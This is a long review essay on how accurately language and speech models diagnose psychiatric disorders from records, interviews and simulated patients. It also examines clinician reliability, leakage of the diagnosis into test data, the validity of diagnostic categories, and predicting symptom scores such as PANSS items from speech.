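*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real patients, using the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six psychiatric centres in China. The researchers deleted the admission diagnosis from the notes and asked three models for the most likely diagnosis. Psychiatrists then compared each answer with the discharge diagnosis, without knowing which model had produced it. GPT-4.0 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases, GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese model, in 69.3%, and GPT-3.5 in 68.8%. Accuracy was similar at all six centres. GPT-4.0 did best on patients over 60 (79%) and worst on adolescents (61%), whose symptoms change more and whose records usually contain less history.

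Only eight patients had autism or a related developmental disorder, and GPT-4.0 recognised all eight. But its positive predictive value for this rare diagnosis was 0.31, which means that it gave the diagnosis to about 26 people, 18 of them wrongly. Most of the 18 had behavioural disorders such as ADHD, and some had intellectual disabilities. Both groups of conditions share signs with autism. Comparisons with healthy people conceal this kind of error, and GPT-4.0 made it although nobody had trained it on such a comparison.

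A second Chinese group, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), set a harder task in *MentalSeek-Dx*. They collected 712 hospital records covering 76 disorders in 16 broad categories of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's manual. They sampled the records to balance the disorders, so rare conditions appear far more often than on a real ward. Each of 18 models received the full list of options. The best models identified the broad category in more than 80% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the exact disorder in only 60% and GPT-5.1 in 54%. Claude scored 88% on obsessive-compulsive and related disorders, but only 40% on mood disorders and 34% on schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders. The group also trained a model on psychiatrists' reasoning steps, and it outperformed all 18.

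GPT-4.0 scored 72% in the inpatient study, while the much newer GPT-5.1 scored 54% on the balanced set. Differences between the patients probably explain most of this gap. More than 80% of the inpatients had a mood disorder, a psychotic disorder, or an anxiety or stress-related disorder, and a few diagnoses dominate within these groups. Recognising common diagnoses raises a model's score much less on the balanced set.

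Both studies left out difficult cases. The inpatient study dropped 2,896 of its 12,819 records, nearly a quarter, because they were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear, and it scored only the main diagnosis for the remaining patients. Sun, Yang and colleagues excluded records with ambiguous conclusions or comorbidity so that each case would have one certain label. Unlike earlier studies, these two don't use healthy controls, but they still don't test the models on doubtful or multiple diagnoses, for which a psychiatrist would most want a second opinion.

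### How a record gives the answer away

A record also reflects the judgment of the person who made the diagnosis. Suppose a psychiatrist begins to suspect mania ten minutes into an interview. She asks about sleep, spending and racing thoughts, and writes down the diagnostic manual's terms "decreased need for sleep" and "flight of ideas". She leaves out the many things the patient said that had no bearing on mania. Deleting the word "bipolar" from her notes still leaves the selected details and diagnostic terms that led to that conclusion.

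Drug names can reveal the diagnosis more directly. Sun, Yu and colleagues used only admission notes, which excludes anything staff learned later. But patients often arrive with a history of treatment, and the researchers left drug names in the text. Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder and clozapine mainly for schizophrenia, so a model could infer the diagnosis from either name without reasoning about symptoms. The team read a sample of cases and found no phrases that consistently revealed the diagnosis, though they accept that these two drugs may have raised the scores. They suggest masking drug names in future studies. Similar accuracy across the six centres does not rule out this effect, because psychiatrists at all six would mention lithium.

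In the extreme case, the text given to a model already states the diagnosis. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) used 145,513 short descriptions of diagnoses that Spanish clinicians had typed into records. Experts had assigned standard codes to about 79,000 of them, and the researchers trained models to do the same. Some entries contained an abbreviated code, which the software replaced with the disorder's full name before training. The best model reached an F1 of 0.87, calculated over all the codes together, so common codes count for more. Such a model could save clinicians a good deal of paperwork, but they had already made the diagnoses it coded, so its score doesn't measure how well it could diagnose patients.

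Leakage doesn't invalidate the accuracy measured on hospital records, because a tool that reads notes on a ward would have the same clues. The obvious way to measure what the tool would add is to compare it with the admission diagnosis that Sun, Yu and colleagues deleted. A model that matches the discharge diagnosis in 72% of cases would be of little use to admitting psychiatrists if they had already matched it in 85%, but could be very useful if they had matched it in 60%. The study does not include this comparison or any other with clinicians, as its authors acknowledge.

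### Interviews that do not ask about symptoms

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, used participants' own spoken accounts, unfiltered by a diagnosing clinician. The 555 participants talked about stressful experiences, how they had coped and who had supported them. Clinicians separately interviewed everyone using the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM Disorders (SCID) to make the diagnoses. About half had a current disorder, and many had more than one, since the team counted 356 diagnoses of anxiety disorder, depression or PTSD among at most 286 people.

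Five models read the transcripts and answered "yes" or "no" for one condition at a time. For each question, the table compares the most accurate model's score with the score for always giving the more common answer.

| Condition | Share who have it | Most accurate model | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 72% | 73% |
| Major depression | 14.6% | 86% | 85% |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 81% | 77% |
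| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 65% | 52% |

For anxiety and depression, then, the best accuracy was about what a model would get by answering "no" every time. The answers were still better than guessing. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 across models and questions.

To learn why models missed people who were ill, Zhu and colleagues asked each model to explain its answer in two or three sentences. They then searched GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations for words about symptoms, impaired functioning and protective factors such as coping or support from friends. For anxiety and PTSD, the explanations contained more symptom words when the model missed a case than when it caught one. For anxiety, explanations of missed cases also contained more words about protective factors. The researchers conclude that the model often identified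 symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be coping.

The finding is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. In the paper's own example of a "no" answer, the model writes that there are "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness". A keyword search that ignored the "no" would count these symptoms as recognised, which could also be why more symptom words were associated with "no" answers for all three conditions. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

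A simpler explanation is that the transcripts did not contain the evidence needed for a diagnosis. The interviewers never asked about symptoms, whereas the SCID consists mostly of questions about them. Somebody with panic attacks may describe a hard year at work without mentioning the attacks. The study did not have clinicians read the same transcripts, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

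### When the model asks the questions

Unlike a speech classifier, a language model can also conduct the interview. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) had newer models question 345 simulated patients. A second language model played each patient from a hidden profile and revealed a symptom only when asked about it. The profiles came from MentalBench's complete, unambiguous cases, so every patient met the full criteria for one disorder.

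Claude Sonnet 5 reached the right diagnosis for 76–77% of patients, depending on which model simulated the patients, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 71–74% and GPT-5.4 for 70–74%. After each answer, the interviewing model had to list the diagnoses it was still considering. The three models' lists included on average only about 60 to 65% of the disorders that the patient's answers had not yet ruled out. Shin and colleagues interpret this as excluding alternatives too early. Their measure is rough and correlated at 0.44 with psychiatrists' ratings of the same lists, but the finding is consistent with MentalBench, where commercial models tended to settle on one diagnosis.

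Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, built their simulated patients from the hospital records covering 76 disorders. One GPT-5.6 Terra agent interviewed each patient in Persian, with access to a notepad, interviewing skills written by experts and the ICD. A second agent diagnosed the patient from the transcript. The two agents ranked the right diagnosis first in 60.5% of 81 new cases, compared with 51.9% for the same model with simple instructions. They did so in 83% of the 53 cases the team had used during development.

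Simulated patients can leak the diagnosis too. The model that wrote each character was given the diagnosis and could add experiences that fitted it. In an earlier check, human experts interviewed 30 of these characters and named the intended diagnosis for 29. With characters played directly from the raw record, they named it for 24. The researchers consider this a sign of better simulation, and the experts did find the new characters more realistic. But the same result would be expected if the diagnosis had shaped the characters.

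In the most realistic test here, the same team then interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists read the transcripts without knowing the models' conclusions and judged that 43 transcripts supported a diagnosis and 58 did not. GPT-5.6 Terra with simple instructions proposed a diagnosis for 31 of those 58, and the specialised agent did so for 19. For the other 43, the model with simple instructions ranked the psychologists' diagnosis first in 26 cases and the specialised agent in 29. The extra instructions therefore helped mostly by reducing the number of unsupported diagnoses.

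The psychologists saw only what the model had asked about, so they may have missed the same illnesses it did. Even so, the model proposed a diagnosis for half of the people whose interviews did not support one, which is a serious weakness for any service that sees people who are worried but not ill. The vignettes and hospital records could hardly reveal this weakness, because nearly everyone in them has a disorder.

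### Does accuracy fall when clinicians have done less of the work?

The next table orders the studies by how much of the diagnostic work a person did before the model started, from most to least.

| What the model works from | Study | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician's written diagnosis | Ortega and colleagues | e5-large, trained on the task | F1 0.87 |
| Invented clinical summary | Song and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 94%, with four options |
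| Textbook case | Sarma and colleagues | o3-pro, with self-check | 78% of diagnoses found, 78% of those listed correct |
| Hospital record, ordinary mix of inpatients | Sun, Yu and colleagues | GPT-4.0 | 72% |
| Hospital record, 76 disorders | Sun, Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Own interview, patient simulated from DSM criteria | Shin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 76–77% |
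| Own interview, patient simulated from a hospital record | Mohammadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 60% |
| Interview that did not ask about symptoms | Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini | 86% for depression, against 85% for always "no" |

Accuracy does seem to fall from textbook cases to records, and it is lowest on the interviews about stress. But the order is uneven, and most of these rows are not comparable. The number of possible answers ranges from two to 85, and some researchers counted only exact matches, while Sarma and colleagues first removed details such as severity from every diagnosis. The mix of patients matters at least as much as the type of text. Accuracy differs by 12 points between the two sets of hospital records, although the older model scored higher, and by more than 20 points between the two groups of simulated patients used to test Mohammadi and colleagues' system.

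Comparisons within one family of cases are more informative. MentalBench and the DIPSY interviews cover the same 23 disorders. The best models were 94% accurate with a complete summary, about 90% with a patient's incomplete account, and about 75% when they had to find the symptoms by asking. The drop can't be due to older models, because the interviewing models were newer, but no longer having four options to choose from may explain part of it. In the other pair, models were 60% accurate both with the hospital records and when interviewing patients simulated from them, but the interviews had the advantages of a newer model and of characters whose author knew the diagnosis. Measuring the effect of the input properly would require giving the same model a summary, a clinician's notes and a raw transcript for the same patients.

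The models also span several generations. Sun, Yu and colleagues ran theirs in January 2025, when GPT-4.0 was no longer new. Zhu and colleagues used small versions such as GPT-5 Mini, which may have worsened their results. Newer models have interviewed simulated patients, but Shin and colleagues used only the clear profiles from MentalBench. The overlapping cases, on which GPT-5.1 and its contemporaries did worst, are public and involve no real patients, so current models could easily be tested on them to find out how much of this weakness remains.

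## Whether diagnostic categories are the right thing to predict

Nearly every test described so far treats a diagnosis as the right answer, whether a psychiatrist made it or the patient reported it. Rocca and colleagues think this is part of the problem. They call diagnoses "deeply useful pragmatic tools" but doubt that the categories correspond to distinct illnesses. They draw on nosology, the theory of how to classify disorders. People with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms, and different diagnoses often share symptoms or occur in the same person. Clinicians also disagree about which diagnosis a patient has. If the categories are flawed in these ways, a model trained on diagnoses learns the flaws along with whatever is accurate in them.

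Rocca and colleagues attribute the low scores of the Danish models that chose among several diagnoses to these faults. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the larger number of people without each condition is enough to explain the drop in the best scores. Research on the diagnoses themselves is a better test of the argument.

### One diagnosis, many combinations of symptoms

The DSM-5 lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires at least five, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. This rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. The same symptom can also take opposite forms, since some patients sleep or eat much less than usual and others much more.

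In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, Fried and Nesse (2015) counted the symptom combinations that 3,703 patients reported on a questionnaire in STAR*D, a large American study of treatments for depression. They found 1,030 different combinations. Nearly half of these, 501, occurred in only one patient each, so 14% of patients had a combination that no one else in the sample had. The most common combination occurred in just 1.8% of patients, and taking severity into account did not reduce the variety.

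In *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013) calculated, from the diagnostic rules alone, how many combinations of symptoms qualify as PTSD. The DSM-5 requires at least one of five symptoms of reliving the trauma, one of two kinds of avoidance, two of seven changes in mood and thinking, and two of six signs of being on edge. The five reliving symptoms can combine in 32 ways, including having none, so 31 meet the rule. The other groups allow 3, 120 and 57 ways, and 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120. The previous edition allowed 79,794. The figure for panic disorder, however, fell from 54,698 to 23,442, as Jarrett (2013) notes in *There are 636,120 ways to have post traumatic stress disorder*.

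The number of possible symptom combinations for PTSD greatly overstates how much patients differ, because adding one optional symptom to any group at least doubles the total, even if hardly any patient has that symptom. How often each combination occurs matters more. National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* summarises a 2024 study in which Spiller and colleagues counted this. The ten most common combinations covered 55% of 46,259 people with depression, 70% of 41,543 people with PTSD and 91% of 3,959 people with probable schizophrenia. Most of the data came from US veterans, and the researchers derived the diagnoses from questionnaires and rating scales, without diagnostic interviews.

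In STAR*D, by contrast, the ten most common combinations of depressive symptoms cannot have covered more than 18% of patients. Spiller and colleagues used a nine-item questionnaire. Nine yes-or-no symptoms can combine in only 512 ways, so Fried and Nesse must have divided symptoms more finely. The variety found therefore depends partly on the questionnaire. Both counts also treat two patients who differ in one symptom as no more alike than two who share almost nothing.

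Differences in symptoms between patients matter most for a speech model when those symptoms are audible. One of the nine symptoms of depression is a change in movement, either agitation or a slowing that can extend to speech, and a patient can meet the criteria without it. Suppose half the depressed patients in a study speak one standard deviation more slowly than healthy people and the other half speak at the usual rate. The average difference is half a standard deviation, so speaking rate looks like a weak marker of depression even though it is a good marker of slowing. A larger sample with the same mix of patients would not make it a stronger marker of depression.

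### Diagnoses that occur together

In *Exploring Comorbidity Within Mental Disorders Among a Danish National Population* (2019), Plana-Ripoll, Pedersen and colleagues examined how often one disorder follows another. They linked health registers for 5.9 million people, everyone born in Denmark who lived there at some point from 2000 to 2016, and sorted diagnoses into ten broad groups. For each of the 90 ordered pairs, they calculated a hazard ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses in the second group among people already diagnosed in the first, divided by the rate among people without a diagnosis in the first.

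All 90 ratios were above 1. The lowest was 2.0, for eating disorders after an intellectual disability, and the highest was 48.6, for an intellectual disability after a developmental disorder such as autism. The absolute risks were also large. Among people diagnosed with a mood disorder before age 20, 31% of men and 38% of women were diagnosed within five years with a disorder from the group that includes anxiety disorders.

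Some of this comorbidity may come from how clinicians assign and record diagnoses. The rate of anxiety and related diagnoses was almost 80 times the usual rate in the first six months after a mood disorder diagnosis, partly because, as Plana-Ripoll and colleagues point out, good clinicians revise their first impressions. The study's registers cover psychiatric hospitals, outpatient departments and emergency visits, so they probably miss many people whose family doctor treats them for a single mild condition. *Psychiatric comorbidity* objects that the study ignored the ICD's ranking rules, under which a more fundamental diagnosis can rule out a lesser one.

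Regier, Narrow and colleagues explain in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) that the 1980 edition of the DSM had a strict hierarchy, in which schizophrenia or major depression displaced diagnoses such as generalised anxiety or PTSD. Later editions removed many of these rules because they hid useful information. The same patient could therefore have one diagnosis in 1980 and three today, so a model trained on diagnoses also learns the rules of a particular manual.

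But the rules are unlikely to explain all of the overlap. *Mental and somatic comorbidity of depression* reports that about two thirds of people with depression in German insurance claims had at least one other mental disorder, and population surveys give 60 to 65%. Most language studies recruit patients with a single diagnosis, who may well be a minority.

The line between illness and health is also unclear. In a survey described in *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria*, 40% of respondents had no symptoms severe enough to count and 26% had more than five. Lowering the threshold by one point on the rating scale changed those figures to 24% and 44%. The number of people fell smoothly as the number of symptoms rose, with no gap to mark a boundary.

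### Shared genetic risk

The largest genetic comparison so far, *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025), used data on just over a million people with at least one of the 14 disorders. Five factors explained, on average, about 66% of the genetic variance that common variants contribute to each disorder. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder formed one factor, and depression, PTSD and anxiety formed another. The main analysis covered only people of European ancestry, so it is uncertain how well the pattern holds in other ancestries.

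This is strong evidence that the disorders are not separate diseases with separate causes, but it does not show that they are all the same. The factors left 87% of the genetic variance of Tourette's syndrome unexplained. The genetic correlation between depression and schizophrenia was only 0.22, whereas an earlier analysis cited in *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* found a correlation of 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

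Genetic similarity is also a poor guide to which disorders will sound alike. Bipolar disorder and schizophrenia are more genetically similar than most pairs of disorders, yet speech models have done better at separating those two than at separating bipolar from unipolar depression. The models detect current symptoms, which can differ considerably between people with similar genetic risk.

### How far clinicians agree

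Researchers usually measure agreement between clinicians with kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing. The correction matters because two clinicians who each diagnose a rare condition at random in 5% of the same patients will agree about 90% of the time, nearly always that the patient does not have it.

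In the DSM-5 field trials, Regier and colleagues had two clinicians interview each patient on separate occasions, at 11 academic centres. The clinicians used their ordinary interview methods and did not know any earlier diagnosis. Unlike most earlier trials, these included patients with several disorders or an unclear presentation. Pooled across centres, agreement between the two clinicians, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for autism, 0.67 for PTSD, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder (the form with full mania), 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

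At the Houston centre, clinicians diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, and kappa was 0.25. Two clinicians guessing at that rate would agree on 54% of patients by chance, so actual agreement must have been about 65%. When the first clinician diagnosed depression, the second agreed only about half the time.

David Kupfer, chair of the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that agreement on depression and anxiety was low partly because these symptoms can change over several weeks, and two separate interviews pick up that change. Regier and colleagues also blame comorbidity. One clinician may record PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses, although they may have noticed the same symptoms. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how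 to use the manual and would persist even if both clinicians saw the patient on the same day.

Agreement between doctors is modest even on written cases, which remove differences in interviewing. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose up to two cases each, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, or 0.48 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than trainees, and experience made no significant difference. Agreement was very high on the bipolar case (94% gave the same diagnosis) and the depression case (88%), but low on the three schizophrenia cases. For one of these, 41% of doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia.

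Depression did well in the written case but badly in the field trials. One clear-cut written case is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty in diagnosing depression comes from patients' other conditions and from differences in what clinicians learn in each interview.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement limits the score that any model can get, even a perfect one. Suppose two clinicians answer a yes-or-no question about each patient, and each gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

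agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two clinicians making a yes-or-no diagnosis agree on 80% of patients, and their errors are independent and equally frequent, each is wrong about 11% of the time. A perfect model tested against one clinician's diagnoses would then score only about 89%, because it would disagree with every mistaken diagnosis. A model that made mistakes independently and as often as the clinicians would score 80%, the same as a second clinician.

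The next table applies this to the field trials. It shows agreement, calculated from the kappa and the share of patients who received the diagnosis at each centre, and the highest score we could expect from a perfect model. The last column shows the score for answering "no" every time.

| Diagnosis and centre | Kappa | Agreement | Score of a perfect model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, Stanford | 0.72 | 91% | 95% | 81% |
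| Bipolar I disorder, Mayo Clinic | 0.73 | 90% | 95% | 75% |
| Bipolar I disorder, San Antonio | 0.27 | 71% | 82% | 72% |
| PTSD, Houston | 0.69 | 85% | 92% | 58% |
| Schizophrenia, Toronto | 0.50 | 77% | 87% | 63% |
| Major depression, Houston | 0.25 | 65% | 78% | 64% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder, Philadelphia | 0.20 | 74% | 85% | 80% |

A perfect model would score 34 points higher than a useless one for PTSD, but only five points higher for generalised anxiety. A study would therefore need a very large sample to show that one model for generalised anxiety was better than another. The ceiling also depends on the clinic. It differs between the two rows for bipolar disorder, although Regier and colleagues tested the same criteria at both clinics.

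Published models for depression often score well above 78%. Such scores are possible because researchers confirm the diagnoses and exclude patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, which also makes the test less like clinical practice.

The calculation assumes that clinicians err independently, but the written cases suggest otherwise. Boberg and colleagues found that wrong answers clustered on particular diagnoses, which they attribute to doctors giving too much weight to a conspicuous symptom. Clinicians who tend to make the same mistake agree more often than equally accurate clinicians who err independently. If they agree 80% of the time, each is therefore wrong more than 11% of the time. A perfect model would then score less than 89%, and a model that had learned the shared mistake could score higher.

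A second ceiling on accuracy applies whichever doctors are right. For each of the nine written cases, a model would match the most doctors by giving the most popular diagnosis. It would match 41% of doctors on the case in which most chose obsessive-compulsive disorder or schizophrenia, and 94% on the bipolar case, with an average of 66% over all nine. So when a language model matches hospital diagnoses 60 or 70% of the time, that rate should be compared with how often a second psychiatrist reading the same notes would match them.

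### Does a model inherit the faults?

How much mistakes in the training labels harm a model depends on the kind of mistake. Random ones do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that clinicians mislabel 11% of patients at random. Among people who speak in a way that is typical of schizophrenia, 89% would still have the right label, and a model trained on enough of them would learn to predict schizophrenia for the whole group. The model could be more accurate than the clinicians who labeled its training data, although a test against their labels would not show this. Random mistakes do more damage in small studies, because they do not average out.

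If doctors at a hospital make a systematic mistake, such as overlooking psychosis in patients with prominent obsessions and diagnosing them with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to make the same mistake. More data will only make it do so more consistently. The model will still score well if the test labels come from the same hospital. Testing it at another hospital would reveal the mistake only if the doctors there did not make it too.

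Even a model that predicted a diagnosis perfectly would give a clinician little information about which symptoms a patient has, because people with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms. The overlap between diagnoses mostly means that one diagnosis per patient is too few, and less that the labels are wrong. A multi-label model can predict several diagnoses without a new classification system.

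### Replacing the categories

Two research programmes have proposed other ways of describing mental illness. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), introduced in 2017, uses statistics to group symptoms that tend to occur together. Closely related symptoms form narrow dimensions, such as insomnia or social anxiety, which combine into broader ones called spectra. These include an internalising spectrum (mainly depression, anxiety and PTSD) and a thought disorder spectrum (mainly psychosis). A general factor at the top reflects how all these problems tend to occur together. Everyone has a position on every dimension, so there is no line between ill and well and no comorbidity in the usual sense.

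The woman in the earlier example, who had been depressed for two months and had heard a voice for three weeks, would score high on the internalising spectrum and perhaps moderately on thought disorder. Clinicians could describe her without choosing between psychotic depression and schizoaffective disorder. The genetic results fit this approach fairly well, since depression, anxiety and PTSD formed one factor and there was some support for a general factor.

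The US National Institute of Mental Health began the other programme, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), around 2010. It starts from basic functions such as responses to threat and reward, memory, language and social communication, which researchers are meant to study across the full range from normal to impaired. They are also meant to combine evidence from genes, brain circuits, behaviour and self-reports, whatever diagnosis the participants have. Researchers studying language in this way might recruit everyone who attends a clinic and look for what predicts disorganised speech. RDoC is a plan for research and does not give clinicians a list of conditions to diagnose.

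Dimensions don't need a cutoff, but someone still has to measure them. They may be easier to measure consistently than diagnoses. In the DSM-5 field trials, adult patients rated their own depression twice, and agreement between the two ratings was above 0.6 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.28 for clinicians' diagnosis of major depression. This comparison favors the patients' ratings, because the same person made both.

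A broad dimension, like a diagnosis, can hide differences. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, argue that sad mood, insomnia, poor concentration and suicidal thoughts differ in important ways, including their underlying biology, so adding them into one severity score discards information. An internalising score would discard more. This is an argument for predicting individual symptoms, though that approach has its own problems.

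### What a diagnosis is for

The best defence of diagnostic categories accepts most of the criticism of them. In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003), Kendell and Jablensky looked for natural boundaries between disorders, which they call zones of rarity because patients with a mixture of the two conditions should be uncommon there. They found little evidence of such boundaries for most disorders, so by this standard most diagnoses are not valid.

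They then separate validity from utility. *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* quotes their view that a diagnosis is useful if it gives "nontrivial information about prognosis and likely treatment outcomes". High blood pressure is a similarly useful category. No gap in the population separates normal from high readings, and doctors have moved the threshold more than once, but the category helps them decide whom to treat.

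Reliability, which kappa measures, is a third property. Doctors with thermometers agree almost perfectly about who has a fever, but fever is not a single disease. Low reliability still limits a diagnosis's usefulness. If clinicians often disagree about a patient's diagnosis, the treatment may depend on which clinician the patient sees.

Diagnoses are useful mainly because so much else depends on them. Researchers test treatments on people with a particular diagnosis, and guidelines organize the results by diagnosis, as the *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorders* do. American insurers use ICD codes for billing. Specialist clinics often accept patients by diagnosis, and in many countries a diagnosis helps people qualify for disability benefits or support at school, which is especially important in autism.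 A patient whose record contained only a position on six dimensions would have trouble getting this care and support.

The part of this defence that concerns treatment has a weakness. Regier and colleagues point out that drug trials for a disorder usually recruit people with that disorder alone, who were a minority among their Houston patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety. Treatment research therefore relies on people with a single disorder, much as language research does, so a diagnosis of depression is a less certain guide to treatment in somebody who also has PTSD and drinks heavily.

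Some diagnostic distinctions are also more useful than others. Telling bipolar from unipolar depression matters a great deal, because antidepressants alone can bring on mania in bipolar patients. The distinction between depression and generalised anxiety often matters less, because the same drugs treat both. It is also among the least reliable, and the two conditions share much of their genetic risk. A model that failed to separate them might do little harm.

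### Which conclusion survives

There is good evidence that diagnoses group together people with different symptoms, overlap heavily and have uneven reliability. But a diagnosis can be worth predicting without being a distinct disease, as Kendell and Jablensky's distinction between validity and utility shows, so these faults are not enough reason to abandon diagnoses as targets. Psychiatrists use the categories every day despite these faults, so the faults alone can't explain why they don't use the models. If anything, a model that gave only HiTOP scores would be harder to introduce, because few guidelines or services could use them.

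Models can account for disagreement between clinicians by predicting a probability for each diagnosis. Researchers could ask several clinicians to assess each patient and train the model on the proportion who chose each diagnosis, instead of on one clinician's answer. For the disputed written case, the target would be 41% obsessive-compulsive disorder, 37% schizophrenia and 22% other diagnoses. A doctor who saw these figures would know that colleagues would be split on this patient, which is a reason to ask more questions. Researchers would score the model on calibration as well as on whether its first choice was right. The drawback is that every patient would need several assessments. Separate interviews would be best, because clinicians who read the same transcript all miss whatever the interviewer failed to ask.

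Predicting a diagnosis as a probability still does not show how patients with that diagnosis differ. An 80% chance of depression could describe a patient who cannot sleep or one who sleeps all day. To distinguish them, a model needs additional targets, such as particular symptoms, their severity or how well the person copes with daily life. Adding these targets while still predicting diagnoses as probabilities is the most defensible option, and it assumes the least about how psychiatry will classify disorders in future. A study that records each symptom separately, including those outside the main diagnosis, can calculate dimensional scores and, if it also records when the symptoms occurred, reconstruct most DSM diagnoses. If a study records only "schizophrenia" or "healthy", the symptoms cannot be recovered later, and the labels will be out of date if the DSM changes its criteria.

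## Predicting symptoms instead of diagnoses

Before diagnosing schizophrenia, a psychiatrist judges whether the patient's speech wanders, whether his face and voice lack emotion, whether he hears voices, and how severe each symptom is. Researchers could train a model to estimate these judgements and leave the diagnosis to the psychiatrist.

Symptoms such as disorganised speech and a flat voice occur in more than one illness, so they can mislead a model that has to predict a diagnosis. A model that predicts symptoms can detect a flat voice, give a high score for blunted affect (reduced expression of emotion), and be right whichever illness is responsible. A patient with three diagnoses poses no special problem either, because each symptom gets its own score.

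Aich, Quynh and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Aid Annotation and Collection of Clinically-Enriched Data*, tried predicting symptoms from the role-played scenes they had earlier used to classify diagnoses. Two clinicians scored participants with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neither on qualities such as fluency, clarity and focus. The clinicians agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.85, and a small language model learned to reproduce their scores from transcripts. The model did worst on the participant's interest in the conversation, which shows partly in body language.

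### The rating scales

Clinicians have rated symptoms on standard scales for decades, mainly to measure whether treatments work. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), the usual scale for schizophrenia, has 30 items, each scored from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). The items cover positive symptoms, which the illness adds, such as delusions; negative symptoms, which are losses, such as reduced emotional expression; and general problems. For depression, clinicians often use the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, on which a total of 17 or more counts as moderate or severe. Patients can also rate their own symptoms on the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8), scoring each from 0 to 3 for the past two weeks. A total of 10 or more is the usual threshold for a fuller assessment.

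The broadest of these scales comes from the Association for Methodology and Documentation in Psychiatry (AMDP) and is common in German-speaking countries. It has 100 items, and a clinician can mark any of them "not assessable" if the interview did not give enough information.

### Eight symptoms from sound alone

*Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (He, Kirdun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind in schizophrenia. The researchers pooled recordings of 453 patients from ten countries, which local teams had made for other studies between 2005 and 2026. Depending on the site, patients talked freely, described pictures, recounted dreams, read aloud or retold stories. Annotators removed the interviewers' voices, and the researchers cut the recordings into 6,664 clips of up to a minute and labeled each clip with the patient's PANSS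 scores.

The models used only the sound of speech, because transcribing is expensive and some sites did not allow it. They predicted eight PANSS items that can signal a relapse. He and colleagues tried 16 algorithms on 119 standard measures of pitch, loudness and timing, on features from a neural network trained on speech in many languages, and on both together. They trained the models on 80% of the patients, tuned on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. The neural network's features gave the best result for six of the eight items.

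He and colleagues measured the root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake, with large mistakes counting for more. They reported an error of 1.5 points or lower, though it was slightly higher for delusions and hallucinations. They describe this accuracy as practically useful, but whether 1.5 points is good depends on how much patients' scores differ. If nearly everyone scores 1 or 2, a model can be within a point of nearly every patient without having learned anything.

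The natural comparison is with always guessing the average score of the people tested. He and colleagues don't give that error, but it follows from their figures for R², the share of the variation between patients that a model explains:

error of guessing the average = error of the model / √(1 − R²)

For delusions, the model's error was 1.53 and R² was 0.18, so guessing the average would have had an error of 1.68.

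| Symptom | Model's error | Error of guessing the average | Variation the model explains | Variation between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 1.53 | 1.68 | 18% | 27% |
| Conceptual disorganisation | 1.11 | 1.34 | 32% | 25% |
| Hallucinations | 1.54 | 1.66 | 14% | 21% |
| Blunted affect | 1.03 | 1.21 | 28% | 16% |
| Social withdrawal | 1.43 | 1.58 | 18% | 21% |
| Lack of spontaneity | 0.86 | 0.96 | 21% | 15% |
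| Mannerisms | 0.88 | 0.91 | 7% | 20% |
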